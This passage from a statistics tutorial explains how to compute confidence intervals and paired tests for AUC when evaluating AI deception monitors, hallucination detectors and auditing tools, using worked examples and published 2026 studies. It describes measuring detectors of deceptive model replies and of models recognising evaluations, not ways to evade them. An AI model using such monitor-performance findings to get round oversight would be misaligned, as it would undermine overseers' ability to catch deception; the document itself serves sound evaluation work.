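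Both intervals had trouble when the positives' and negatives' scores were unequally spread. The logit interval's median coverage fell to 89% when the positives' scores were half as spread out as the negatives', and it also fell when they were two or three times as spread out. These medians pool test sets of 40 to 200 cases. DeLong's variance does not assume equal spread, so in theory the shortfall should shrink as both classes grow, but an evaluator with a few dozen cases cannot count on that. Unequal spread is a practical concern because deceptive replies may well be more varied than honest ones.

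A second set of simulations shows what happens at higher AUCs. Cho, Matthews and Harel (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for the Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, were mainly interested in missing labels, but they also tested five Wald intervals on complete data. Their test sets had 50, 100 or 200 cases, of which 50% or 70% were positive. Average coverage for three of the methods was:

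| True AUC | DeLong | Hanley-McNeil | Newcombe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 93.7% | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| 0.90 | 91.4% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| 0.95 | 88.8% | 91.9% | 94.0% |
| 0.99 | 78.7% | 88.0% | 89.2% |

At a true AUC of 0.90, DeLong's interval lay entirely above the true value in 7.9% of data sets and entirely below it in 0.7%. Misses above the true value are more common because a sample that happens to produce a high AUC also produces a small standard error. A narrow Wald interval around an AUC of 0.98 may therefore lie entirely above the true value.

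The Newcombe method in the table is Robert Newcombe's 2006 modification of the Hanley-McNeil formula. In the numerator, it replaces both class sizes with their average, N:

Variance = A(1 − A) × [2N − 1 − (3N − 3) / ((2 − A)(1 + A))] / [(m − 1)(n − 1)]

Cho and colleagues use m − 1 and n − 1 in the denominator, both here and in their version of the Hanley-McNeil formula, which makes the intervals slightly wider. With Newcombe's change, the standard error also no longer depends on which class is called positive. For 20 cases of one class and 980 of the other at an AUC of 0.80, the original formula gives 0.060 or 0.038, depending on which class is called positive, while Newcombe's gives 0.051 for both. His formula is a useful compromise when only the AUC and class sizes are available, and the logit conversion works with it too.

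### The case against normal approximations in AI evaluations

Wald intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent values is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using such intervals for AI evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated benchmarks on which a model's true accuracy was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions its coverage was lower. On a real set of 20 tool-use questions, some intervals extended outside the 0 to 100% range and others had zero width.

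For accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacing the Wald interval with either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval contains every possible true accuracy that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed accuracy, where the standard error is calculated separately for each possible value. The Bayesian interval is calculated by treating all accuracies as equally likely at first, then updating on the number of right and wrong answers. In simulations, both had close to 95% coverage even in very small samples. For the Bayesian interval this is partly by design, since the simulated accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, its coverage generally stayed at least as good as the Wald interval's.

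Bowyer and colleagues' main experiments do not include the AUC, but their warning applies to it at least as strongly. Simulations by Kottas and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues found the same impossible limits and low coverage. The smaller class limits precision, so a set of 200 answers with five correct ones behaves more like a sample of five, even though it is larger than any benchmark Bowyer and colleagues simulated.

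The normal approximation works for the AUC when a test set has many cases in both classes. The AUC is not a simple average of independent values, but its error is then close to the sum of two such averages, one of the positives' placement values and one of the negatives'. DeLong's method depends on this approximation. Bowyer and colleagues therefore go too far, for the AUC, when they write that the CLT cannot provide intervals at all for metrics that are not simple averages.

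The remedies are harder to apply to an AUC, because a Wilson interval is calculated from a number of independent trials and an AUC has no such number. Treating model A's 25 pairs as 25 trials gives an interval from 0.70 to 0.96, which is far too narrow because the pairs share replies. Treating its ten replies as ten trials gives 0.57 to 0.98. Kottas and colleagues tested the ten-trial version's method and found coverage near 95% at a true AUC of 0.9, but as low as 92% at lower true AUCs.

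Wilson's principle can still be used with a standard error made for AUCs, such as Hanley-McNeil. Model A's interval then contains every possible true AUC within 1.96 standard errors of its observed AUC of 0.88, with the standard error recalculated for each candidate value. This interval runs from 0.50 to 0.98, close to the logit interval. A Bayesian interval would need a model of how scores are distributed in both classes, and with a handful of positives the interval would depend heavily on that model.

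### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap, which AI papers use widely, replaces formulas with computation. It treats the test set as the whole population. A program draws cases from the test set at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the original. Some cases appear several times and others not at all. The program calculates the AUC of the new set and repeats the process, usually at least 1,000 times.

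The percentile bootstrap takes the middle 95% of these AUCs as the interval. Model A's set is small enough that we can calculate this interval exactly from every possible resample. If each resample contains five deceptive and five honest replies, the interval is 0.60 to 1.00. The upper limit is 1 because 21% of resamples leave out the replies that cause the misranked pairs. The interval excludes 0.5, so it is more optimistic than the exact test or the logit interval.

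A bootstrap that keeps the class sizes fixed in this way is called stratified. An unstratified bootstrap draws from all the cases together, so the number of positives varies between resamples. With five positives among 200 cases, about 0.6% of resamples contain no positives, so their AUC is undefined. Stratifying avoids this and suits a finished test set whose class sizes are already known.

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1987, takes its limits from the same resampled AUCs as the percentile method but uses two corrections to shift the percentiles. One depends on how many resampled AUCs fall below the original estimate. The other allows for the standard error changing with the AUC, and programs usually estimate it by recalculating the AUC with one case left out at a time. BCa can correct some of the skewness that the percentile method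 handles badly, but it has to estimate both corrections from the same few cases.

No version of the bootstrap can produce a kind of case that the test set lacks. Suppose a detector fails badly on one in ten positives. A sample of five positives will contain none of these 59% of the time, and every resample will then lack them too. The chance is 28% with 12 positives and 0.5% with 50.

The bootstrap also underestimates the variation that the sample does contain. With five positives and many negatives, the bootstrap variance is on average about four-fifths of the true variance, because it is calculated from the positives' placement values around their own average, dividing by five instead of four. Bowyer and colleagues also found low bootstrap coverage in small samples, both for accuracy and for the F1 score, which combines a detector's precision with its detection rate.

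### Five correct answers among 200

For example, Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, audited four methods of detecting hallucinations in the answers of two small language models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, both compressed to run on modest hardware. Each model answered 200 trivia questions without looking anything up. Llama got 12 right and Qwen got five.

The token-margin detector uses the probabilities the model gave the words in its answer. The other three compare that answer with five more the model generates for the same question. The lexical baseline measures how many words the answers share, semantic entropy measures how many different meanings they have, and SelfCheckGPT-NLI counts contradictions.

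Mittal and Mittal calculated 95% intervals from 1,000 stratified resamples. Dividing an interval's width by 3.92 gives the approximate implied standard error. The table compares this with the standard error from the Hanley-McNeil formula, which differs depending on which class is positive. The audit uses hallucinations as the positive class in its glossary but correct answers in its results section.

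| Model and detector | AUC and bootstrap interval | Implied standard error | Formula, hallucinations positive | Formula, correct answers positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, lexical baseline | 0.836 (0.746 to 0.908) | 0.041 | 0.044 | 0.073 |
| Llama, SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 0.723 (0.543 to 0.883) | 0.087 | 0.064 | 0.085 |
| Llama, token margin | 0.718 (0.573 to 0.838) | 0.068 | 0.065 | 0.086 |
| Llama, semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499 to 0.859) | 0.092 | 0.069 | 0.087 |
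| Qwen, semantic entropy | 0.892 (0.798 to 0.964) | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.096 |
| Qwen, token margin | 0.887 (0.815 to 0.946) | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.098 |
| Qwen, lexical baseline | 0.873 (0.767 to 0.965) | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.102 |
| Qwen, SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 0.856 (0.720 to 0.960) | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.107 |

The token-margin detector on Qwen has the narrowest interval in the table, although it is based on only five correct answers. Its implied standard error is 0.033, compared with 0.048 or 0.098 from the formula and 0.073 from a model with normally distributed scores of equal spread.

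The interval is narrow because the five correct answers happened to have similar placement values, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.07, whereas the models behind the formulas predict between 0.10 and 0.22. The detector may be that consistent, but five values are too few to show it. If Qwen had given one more correct answer and the detector had ranked it in the middle of the wrong ones, the AUC would have fallen from 0.887 to 0.823, close to the lower limit of the published interval.

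DeLong's method uses the same placement values and would give nearly the same standard error as the bootstrap, so a logit interval based on it would also be too narrow. With so few positives, it is safer to take the standard error from a model of the scores. The normal model gives a standard error of 0.073 and a logit interval from 0.65 to 0.97, more than twice as wide as the published one. Five correct answers are too few to check the normal model's assumption about the scores, but the interval doesn't require those five to be typical.

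### The reported ranking reversal

Mittal and Mittal's main finding is that the ranking of the detectors "actively inverts" between the two models. The lexical baseline came first on Llama and third on Qwen, while semantic entropy came last on Llama and first on Qwen. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings was −0.80, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Four detectors are too few for this correlation to mean much. Of the 24 ways to rank them, eight have a correlation of at least 0.80, positive or negative, with any given ranking. Two unrelated rankings would therefore correlate this strongly one time in three, a two-sided p-value of 0.33. Even a complete reversal would have a p-value of 0.083.

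The rank correlation also depends on two tiny gaps, and it would have been zero if both had gone the other way. On Llama, SelfCheckGPT-NLI scored 0.005 higher than the token margin, or about 11 pairs out of 2,256. On Qwen, semantic entropy scored higher than the token margin by the same amount, or about five pairs out of 975.

Mittal and Mittal acknowledge that the small number of correct answers limits what they can conclude about either ranking, but they present the reversal as a counterexample to the idea that rankings transfer between models. It is a weak counterexample, because the true rankings could be the same on both models. Their advice to test a detector again on the model it will monitor is sensible even without the reversal.

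### An AUC of exactly 1

If every positive case scores higher than every negative case, the AUC is 1 in every bootstrap resample, so the bootstrap interval runs from 1 to 1. The BCa correction doesn't help, because the resampled AUCs don't vary. The logit interval also fails, because the logit of 1 is infinite.

Gautam and colleagues published many intervals of this kind. To check SimpleAudit, they compared ten safe runs with ten altered ones under 12 combinations of grading model, questioning model and target size. Five of the 12 AUCs were 1.000, each with a percentile bootstrap interval of 1.000 to 1.000. When they applied the same check to one of the scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool, 10 of 12 intervals had zero width.

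In their other results, the AUC for the smallest target was 0.890, with an interval from 0.710 to 1.000, when they used a smaller grading model with the same questioning model. Because the AUC can vary this much, a perfect result needs a lower confidence limit, which several methods can calculate.

One method works for any distribution of scores. Match each of the ten safe runs with a different altered run, so that no run appears twice. If the runs are independent, so are these ten pairs, and all ten come out in the right order with a probability of at most A¹⁰, where A is the true AUC. Perfect separation requires all ten to be right. If A were 0.69, this would happen at most 2.5% of the time, so 0.69 is a safe lower limit for a 95% interval. For N cases in the smaller class, the general formula is

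Lower limit = 0.025^(1/N)

A common shortcut uses the total number of cases instead of the number of matched pairs. In 2009 a user of Stata's *roctab* command got an interval from 0.00023 to 0.05006 for an AUC of 1 on 109 cases. Stata replied that this was a bug and suggested treating the result as 109 successes in 109 trials, which gives a lower limit of 0.967. For another set the user mentioned, with 47 cases and 15 positives, the shortcut would give a lower limit of 0.92, while the matched pairs guarantee only 0.78.

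For ten runs of each kind, the available methods give very different lower limits:

| Method | Lower limit when 10 and 10 cases separate perfectly |
|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 1.00 |
| Modified Wald interval with continuity correction | 0.975 |
| Exact calculation, exponential scores | 0.85 |
| Wilson interval, 20 trials | 0.84 |
| Exact binomial interval, 20 trials | 0.83 |
| Wilson's principle with Hanley-McNeil standard errors | 0.80 |
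| Exact binomial interval, 10 separate pairs | 0.69 |

Kottas and colleagues see an advantage in the continuity-corrected interval because it still exists at an AUC of 1. But its width there comes entirely from a correction of 1/(2 × total cases), which is only 0.025 for 20 runs. The exponential calculation uses the score model behind Hanley and McNeil's formula, under which a true AUC of 0.85 would produce perfect separation in about 2.5% of studies of this size. The two intervals that count all 20 runs as trials have lower limits close to 0.85, so they are reasonable for well-behaved scores, although their coverage isn't guaranteed.

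Cho and colleagues also mention, but did not simulate, an exact method for AUCs close to 1 that Nancy Obuchowski and Michael Lieber published in 2002.

An evaluator with a perfect result can report the class sizes, that no pairs were misranked, and the guaranteed lower limit, and can add a model-based limit if the scores support one. For Gautam and colleagues' perfect results, that would mean reporting an AUC of 1.00 from ten safe and ten altered runs, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 1. Raising the guaranteed lower limit to 0.95 would require perfect separation between the classes with 72 cases in each.

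## Comparing two models on the same cases

The right test for a difference between two AUCs depends on which cases each scorer scored. In a paired comparison, both score the same labelled cases. In an unpaired comparison, they score different ones, as when two teams publish results from separate test sets. Many AI evaluations fit neither description because they give every model the same prompts but measure each model on its own replies, so the replies and their labels differ.

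The evaluations described earlier include all of these designs. The 12 models in EvalDetectBench read the same 746 transcripts, and the 15 models in DECOR graded the same 600 replies, so both comparisons are paired. SimpleAudit's AUCs for its three model sizes come from separate runs, so they are unpaired. In Mittal and Mittal's audit, Llama and Qwen answered the same questions, but each detector scored different answers, with different labels, for the two models.

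### Models measured on their own replies

When two models are tested on replies they wrote themselves, a gap in AUC may come from the replies. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained a small model to read a question and another model's answer and estimate the probability that the answer is correct. They then applied it, unchanged, to answers from 13 models not used in its training. Its AUC ranged from 0.783 on answers by Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 on answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro. This gap of 0.080 cannot reflect a difference between scorers, because the same scorer was used throughout. If each model had graded its own answers, readers might well have taken a gap of that size as a difference in self-knowledge.

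AUC also varied with difficulty. On the main test set, the same scorer had an AUC of 0.724 on easy benchmarks, 0.909 on medium ones and 0.840 on hard ones. Part of a scorer's AUC can come from recognising hard questions without judging the answers. To remove this effect, Hayes and colleagues took 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others had not, and ranked answers only against other answers to the same question. The average AUC was 0.726, compared with 0.863 on the full test set.

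To find out which of two models is the better scorer, an evaluator can pool both models' replies and have each model score the whole pool, which makes the comparison paired. If the aim is to learn which model better recognises its own mistakes, each model has to score its own replies, but the difference in AUC then depends on the replies as well as the models' scoring ability.

Giving two models the same prompts does not allow a paired AUC test, because one model can reply deceptively and the other honestly to the same prompt. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of how models' confidence relates to deception, sensibly pairs two responses to the same item when it compares deception rates, but gives each condition's AUC a separate bootstrap interval. It reports an AUC only if each class has at least ten responses. An evaluator who wants an interval for the difference between the two AUCs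 can resample whole prompts, which also works when prompts have repeated replies.

### DeLong's paired test

Suppose model B scores the same ten replies as model A. The table lists both models' scores and placement values, with the deceptive replies first.

| Reply | A's score | B's score | A's placement value | B's placement value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive 1 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
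| Deceptive 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deceptive 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Deceptive 4 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Deceptive 5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Honest 1 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Honest 2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Honest 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Model B's placement values average 0.80 in each class, so its AUC is 0.80, and model A leads by 0.08. The test that DeLong and colleagues proposed in 1988 applies their method for a single AUC to the differences in the last column instead of to placement values. The differences have a variance of 0.032 among the deceptive replies and 0.012 among the honest ones. Dividing each variance by five and adding the results gives 0.0064 + 0.0024 = 0.0088. The standard error is the square root of this sum, 0.094.

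The test statistic z is the gap divided by its standard error, 0.08/0.094, or about 0.85. This is below the 1.96 required for significance in a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the p-value is 0.39. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.10 to 0.26, so the data are compatible with either a large lead for model A or a moderate lead for model B.

If the two AUCs had come from different replies, their variances would add. Model A's is 0.0128 and model B's is 0.0240, so the standard error of the difference would be √0.0368 = 0.192, about twice the paired figure. Pairing lowers the standard error because both models rank the fifth deceptive reply too low and the first honest reply too high, and these shared errors cancel in the difference.

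The general formula is

Standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two AUCs and r is the correlation between the two AUC estimates. With placement values,

r = (Cpos/m + Cneg/n) / (SE_A × SE_B)

where Cpos is the covariance between the two models' placement values across the positives, and Cneg is the same for the negatives. For models A and B, Cpos is 0.02 and Cneg is 0.05. The numerator is 0.014, the denominator is 0.0175, and r is 0.80.

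*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same formula for comparing two models' accuracy and calls the gain from pairing "free" because it requires no extra questions. Miller recommends publishing the correlation along with the difference and its standard error. For an AUC, this would let readers test a gap without the individual scores.

Few evaluations publish r, so a reader often has to try several values. In DECOR, the highest and lowest AUCs among six of the models differed by 0.020, and each AUC had a standard error of about 0.012. For that gap, z is 1.2 if r is 0, 1.7 if r is 0.5 and 2.6 if r is 0.8. A reader therefore cannot tell from the published numbers whether the gap is significant, even before allowing for having picked the two most extreme models. A reader who can obtain the correlation between the two models' scores can convert it into r using a table in *A method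 of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), which assumes that scores are normally distributed.

### Overlapping intervals

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. This check is too strict. Two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors of one model plus 1.96 of the other. The standard error of the gap is always smaller than that sum implies, unless the two models' errors are perfectly opposed. If both AUCs have the same standard error, the requirements are:

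| Criterion | Gap needed, in standard errors of one AUC | Gap needed if that standard error is 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals do not overlap | 3.92 | 0.18 |
| Unpaired test is significant | 2.77 | 0.12 |
| Paired test is significant, r = 0.5 | 1.96 | 0.09 |
| Paired test is significant, r = 0.8 | 1.24 | 0.06 |

With 50 cases per class and an AUC of 0.80, the standard error is 0.045. If the correlation r between the two models' AUC estimates is 0.8, the difference between them can be statistically significant even when each AUC lies well inside the other's confidence interval.

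In an invented example by Miller, two models score 65.5% and 63.0% on a mathematics test, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Their confidence intervals overlap slightly, between about 64.1% and 64.4%, but the paired interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, so the first model is significantly better.

Bajwa and Poesio tested their five probes on a pool of deception cases unlike those used in training. The best had an AUC of 0.722, with an interval from 0.69 to 0.76, and another had 0.679, with an interval from 0.64 to 0.72. An unpaired test of this gap gives a z of about 1.6. But the probes judged the same cases, so the gap would be significant if r, the correlation between the two AUC estimates, were above roughly 0.35. It could easily be that high for two probes that read the same model's internal activity, but only a paired test would show whether it is.

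Nayan and colleagues warn against reading much into fine rankings at the top because the intervals of Qwen3-14B and Gemma2-27B-Instruct, the two best of their 37 models at recognising an evaluation, overlap. Their caution is reasonable, but the overlap alone does not support it. The relevant evidence is the direct test of those two models, which they ran as part of comparing all 666 pairs. They found 381 significant differences among those pairs after correcting for the number of tests.

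In a single planned comparison, if two intervals of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors do not overlap, the gap is significant whatever the value of r.

### Showing that two models are equally good

Models A and B do not differ significantly, but an interval from −0.10 to 0.26 does not show that they perform equally well. The true gap can be quite uncertain even when the observed gap is zero. *An Exploratory Pilot Analysis of Paired PD-L1 and Siglec-15 SPR Sensorgrams* (2026) compared two scores based on blood markers in 13 patients, seven in one class and six in the other. The two AUCs were identical, but the 95% interval for the gap ran from −0.095 to 0.119.

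To claim that two models are equally good, an evaluator must first choose an equivalence margin, the largest gap that would not matter in practice. The usual procedure tests whether the true gap is above the lower margin and whether it is below the upper one, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed if the 90% interval for the gap lies inside the margins. For models A and B, the 90% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.23, which is too wide to show equivalence within 0.05. With that margin, the standard error would have to be below 0.030 even if the observed gap were zero.

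A non-inferiority test is one-sided. Suppose a company wants to replace an expensive deception monitor with a cheaper one and will accept a loss of up to 0.05 in AUC. It needs to show only that the loss is no larger than that, and the cheaper monitor may be better by any amount. If model B were the cheaper monitor, its loss could be as large as 0.23 by the same calculation, so it would fail the test.

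The evaluator should choose the margin before seeing the results, based on the consequences of using a worse monitor, because a margin chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough for the test to pass. Standard statistics software such as NCSS can run both equivalence and non-inferiority tests for paired AUCs, as described in its manual chapter *Comparing Two ROC Curves*.

### The paired bootstrap

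A paired bootstrap works like the stratified bootstrap for one AUC, except that each redrawn case keeps both models' scores. Each resample gives a gap between the two AUCs, and the middle 95% of these gaps form a percentile interval. Drawing separate samples for the two models would break the pairing and make the interval too wide.

The bootstrap also works for statistics that have no simple formula, such as the area under part of the curve. *pROC*, a widely used R package, uses it slightly differently. It takes the standard deviation of 2,000 resampled gaps as the standard error, divides the observed gap by it and treats the result as a z statistic.

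The choice of interval matters for models A and B. They disagree on only two of the 25 pairs, the third deceptive reply against each of the first two honest replies. Model A ranks both pairs correctly, so model B cannot have the higher AUC in any resample. The exact percentile interval runs from 0 to 0.32, and 38% of resamples show no gap. The standard deviation of the resampled gaps is 0.093, which gives nearly the same z as DeLong's test and an interval that extends well below zero.

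The percentile interval is misleading here because the whole gap depends on one deceptive reply. Without it, both models would have an AUC of 0.85. A new sample might easily contain a reply that model B handles better, but resampling the existing replies cannot produce one.

Researchers with small test sets have handled this weakness in different ways. *TRAPS* (2026), which compares models that predict the treatment cancer patients received, uses 10,000 paired resamples. It marks results based on fewer than 15 cases in the smaller class as unstable and does not interpret them as significant. In the blood-marker study, a comparison with ten cases in each class gave a gap of 0.050, with an interval from −0.150 to 0.270. With an interval that wide, the study could hardly have distinguished a useless combination of markers from a very good one.

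### The permutation test

A permutation test asks how often a gap as large as the observed one would arise if it made no difference which model produced which score. *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* describes the procedure. For each case, the program swaps the two models' predictions with a probability of one half. It then recalculates the gap and repeats the process B times, typically 1,000. The p-value for an AUC gap is

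p = (1 + number of shuffled gaps at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

A two-sided test ignores the sign of the gaps. The evaluator must put the scores on a common scale before swapping them between models, and can do so by replacing each model's scores with ranks. Braun and Alonzo (2008), in *A modified sign test for comparing paired ROC curves*, avoid the scale problem by shuffling the case labels within each model instead of swapping scores.

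Ten replies allow only 1,024 patterns of swaps, so the p-value can be calculated exactly. After conversion to ranks, 512 of these patterns give a gap of at least 0.08 in either direction, so p is 0.50. DeLong's test gave a p-value of 0.39.

The ten replies contain little information, because only four of them affect the gap when their scores are swapped between the two models: the third and fourth deceptive replies and the first two honest ones. The largest gap that any pattern of swaps produces is 0.12, and one pattern in eight produces it, so no reassignment of these scores could give a p-value below 0.125.

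For a small set, the main advantage of the permutation test is that it does not depend on a normal approximation or a standard error estimated from a handful of cases. Its drawback is that it gives a p-value without an interval, so it cannot show how large the gap might be. It also tests whether the two models' scores are interchangeable, which is a stricter hypothesis than equal AUCs, because two models can have the same AUC with differently shaped curves. *A permutation test sensitive to differences in areas for comparing ROC curves* (Bandos, Rockette and Gur, 2005) presents a version designed to respond mainly to differences in AUC.

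With a few dozen cases per class, DeLong's confidence interval for the difference in AUC and a permutation p-value work well together. If they lead to different conclusions, the result is too fragile to support a claim about either model.

### Two tests from 2026

Hayes and colleagues used DeLong's paired test to compare their scorer with simpler methods on the same 1,953 answers. The scorer had an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.649 for the best simpler method, which combined a model's stated confidence with the length of its answer. From the published intervals, this gap is about 14 standard errors even ignoring the pairing. The answers are not fully independent, because several models answered the same questions, but no plausible correction for this would make so large a gap statistically insignificant.

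A commercial decision model called Jev could not process images, so it scored only 1,718 text answers, with an AUC of 0.666. To compare the two models on the same cases, Hayes and colleagues recalculated their own scorer's AUC on those answers and got 0.868. Two methods based on repeated sampling also ran only on text, and Hayes and colleagues left them out of the paired tests.

In contrast, many of the gaps that Phalod (2026) tested in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* are small. Five open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a test of reasoning and knowledge, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Phalod compared two signals for picking out a model's correct answers, the model's own true-or-false verdict on each answer and the length-adjusted probability it had given that answer. Both signals rank the same answers with the same labels,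 so the comparison is paired.

Phalod calculated 95% intervals for the gap from 2,000 bootstrap resamples. With two wordings of the verification prompt, this made 20 comparisons, and seven intervals include zero. With the default wording, the results for four of them were:

| Model and test | AUC of verdict minus AUC of probability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.331 | 0.293 to 0.369 |
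| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, ARC-Challenge | −0.049 | −0.100 to 0.002 |
| Phi-2, TruthfulQA | 0.018 | −0.038 to 0.071 |
| Qwen-1.5B, TruthfulQA | −0.063 | −0.120 to −0.008 |

The advantage for Qwen-7B is clear. Phi-2's interval on TruthfulQA runs from a loss of almost 0.04 to a gain of 0.07, so the result, which Phalod calls "mildly positive", shows neither an improvement nor equivalence within 0.05.

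For Qwen-1.5B on TruthfulQA, the verdict was significantly worse than the probability with the default prompt, while with the other prompt the gap was 0.010 and its interval included zero. These results do not establish that the prompts differ, because a significant gap and a non-significant one can be similar in size. The verdicts had AUCs of 0.548 and 0.620 on the same answers, so a paired test between the two prompts could have shown whether they differ.

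Phalod also compares the verdict with a probability that is not adjusted for length. Selecting answers by the unadjusted probability gives a separate set of answers with their own labels, so the comparison is no longer paired, even though one model produced both sets. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-7B's AUC was 0.742 with the unadjusted probability and 0.667 with the verdict, but some of that gap may come from the different answers. Error rates separately support Phalod's view that the unadjusted probability is often the better practical choice. When Qwen-7B answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, its error rate was 25.7% with the unadjusted probability and 35.1% with the verdict.

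### Testing an added feature

Researchers often ask whether an extra feature improves a detector, for example whether adding reply length improves a deception probe. Statisticians call the two versions nested, because the smaller model is the larger one with the new feature's coefficient set to zero. DeLong's test can give badly misleading results if researchers use the same data to fit both versions and to compare their AUCs.

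Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, showed this with simulated sets of 500 cases. They fitted logistic regressions with and without a second feature and applied DeLong's test to the fitted scores. When the second feature was useless, the test should have found a significant difference 5% of the time, but it did so in at most 0.6% of data sets. It also missed real improvements. When the second feature was unrelated to the first and its average differed by 0.2 standard deviations between the classes, DeLong's test detected its contribution only 10% to 20% of the time, compared with about 60% for a likelihood ratio test of its coefficient.

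The reason is that fitting gives a useless feature a small coefficient that is rarely zero, with a sign and size that fit the noise in the data, so the gap tends to be positive and tiny. *Inference For The Difference In The Area Under The ROC Curve* (Heller, Seshan and colleagues) derives the gap's distribution for models fitted by maximising the AUC. With one useless feature and n cases, 2n times the gap is distributed in large samples like a constant times the square of a normal variable. DeLong's test instead assumes that the gap itself is normally distributed around zero.

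Vickers and colleagues concluded that comparing AUCs has "vastly inferior statistical properties". Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, replied that the simulations behind this conclusion had misused the test, which is meant for comparing two finished models on a test set that was not used to develop either one. When they simulated that situation with 50 cases per class, the false positive rate was close to 5% (5.3% for two unrelated scorers with no ability and 4.5% for two correlated scorers with a true AUC of about 0.86). The same holds for nested models if the test data are new.

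The two sides are partly answering different questions. Testing the coefficient is a way to find out whether the feature carries any information that the existing ones lack, whereas DeLong's test on new data compares how well two particular fitted probes rank cases. A useful feature can fail DeLong's test because the training set was too small to estimate its coefficient well.

Tests of the coefficient can give too many false positives in small sets. Chen and colleagues found that with 30 positives, 60 negatives and 16 features, the likelihood ratio test gave false positives 10.3% of the time, and the Wald test, which divides the coefficient by its standard error, did so 7.8% of the time. A probe that uses thousands of internal values from a few dozen cases is much further from the conditions these tests need, so a separate test set is the safer choice.

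A feature with a significant coefficient may improve the AUC too little to be worth including. In data on 206 patients with pancreatic lesions, Heller and colleagues found that recent weight loss was a significant predictor of high-risk lesions (p = 0.006) but raised the AUC only from 0.794 to 0.813. For differences this small, they calculate a confidence interval for the square root of the difference in AUC and then square its limits. In their simulations of 500 cases, this gave accurate coverage where the ordinary interval did not, but the method applies only when the feature has some real effect.

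Cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test set, does not fully solve the problem. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) used it to compare models with and without AI-generated quality ratings, and applied DeLong's test to the held-out results. This avoids scoring a case with a model fitted to it, but the training sets overlap, so the results from different parts are not independent. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied DeLong's test to cross-validated predictions from training procedures that were equally good by design. The test found a significant difference 21% of the time, and 77% of the time when the cross-validation was repeated 30 times and all the results were used.

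One alternative is to repeat the training within every bootstrap resample. *An Interaction-Aware Decision Framework for FDIC-Assisted Distressed Bank Acquisitions* (2026) did this for models of 55 bank takeovers and got wider intervals than with fixed predictions, from about 0.25 to 0.82 for each model's AUC. For scarce data, Zeng and colleagues suggest a t-test corrected for the overlap between training sets. An evaluator who compares finished probes or off-the-shelf AI models on new cases needs neither method, because nothing is refitted and DeLong's paired test applies directly.

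## How many labelled cases are enough

The AUCs of models A and B differed by 0.08 on ten replies, with a standard error of 0.094. A real gap of that size would usually go undetected on so few replies. An evaluator can avoid this by calculating beforehand how many cases the comparison needs. The number depends on the size of the gap, the two AUCs, the correlation r between their estimates, and the power the evaluator wants.

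*powerROC* (Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen, 2025), which describes a web tool for planning AUC comparisons, reports that many medical studies use a rule of thumb of 100 positives and 100 negatives. With that many cases, a single model with an AUC of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval about 0.12 wide. Grolleau and colleagues recommend a width of at most 0.10, which takes about 150 cases per class. No single number works for comparing two models, and they stress that even the size of the gap between the two AUCs is not enough to determine the sample size.

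### Deriving the formula

Suppose that two models' true AUCs differ by δ and that each class has N cases. Over repeated test sets, the observed gap varies around δ with a standard error SE. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the gap is significant if it is more than 1.96 SE from zero. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below the mean. For 80% power, that point has to sit at the significance threshold:

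δ − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE, so δ = 2.80 SE

The variance of one AUC is approximately V/N, where V is the sum of Vpos and Vneg. Under the Hanley-McNeil assumption of exponential scores, V = Q1 + Q2 − 2A². Putting both models' values into the formula for the standard error of a paired gap, and squaring 2.80 to get 7.85, gives

N = 7.85 × [V₁ + V₂ − 2r√(V₁V₂)] / δ²

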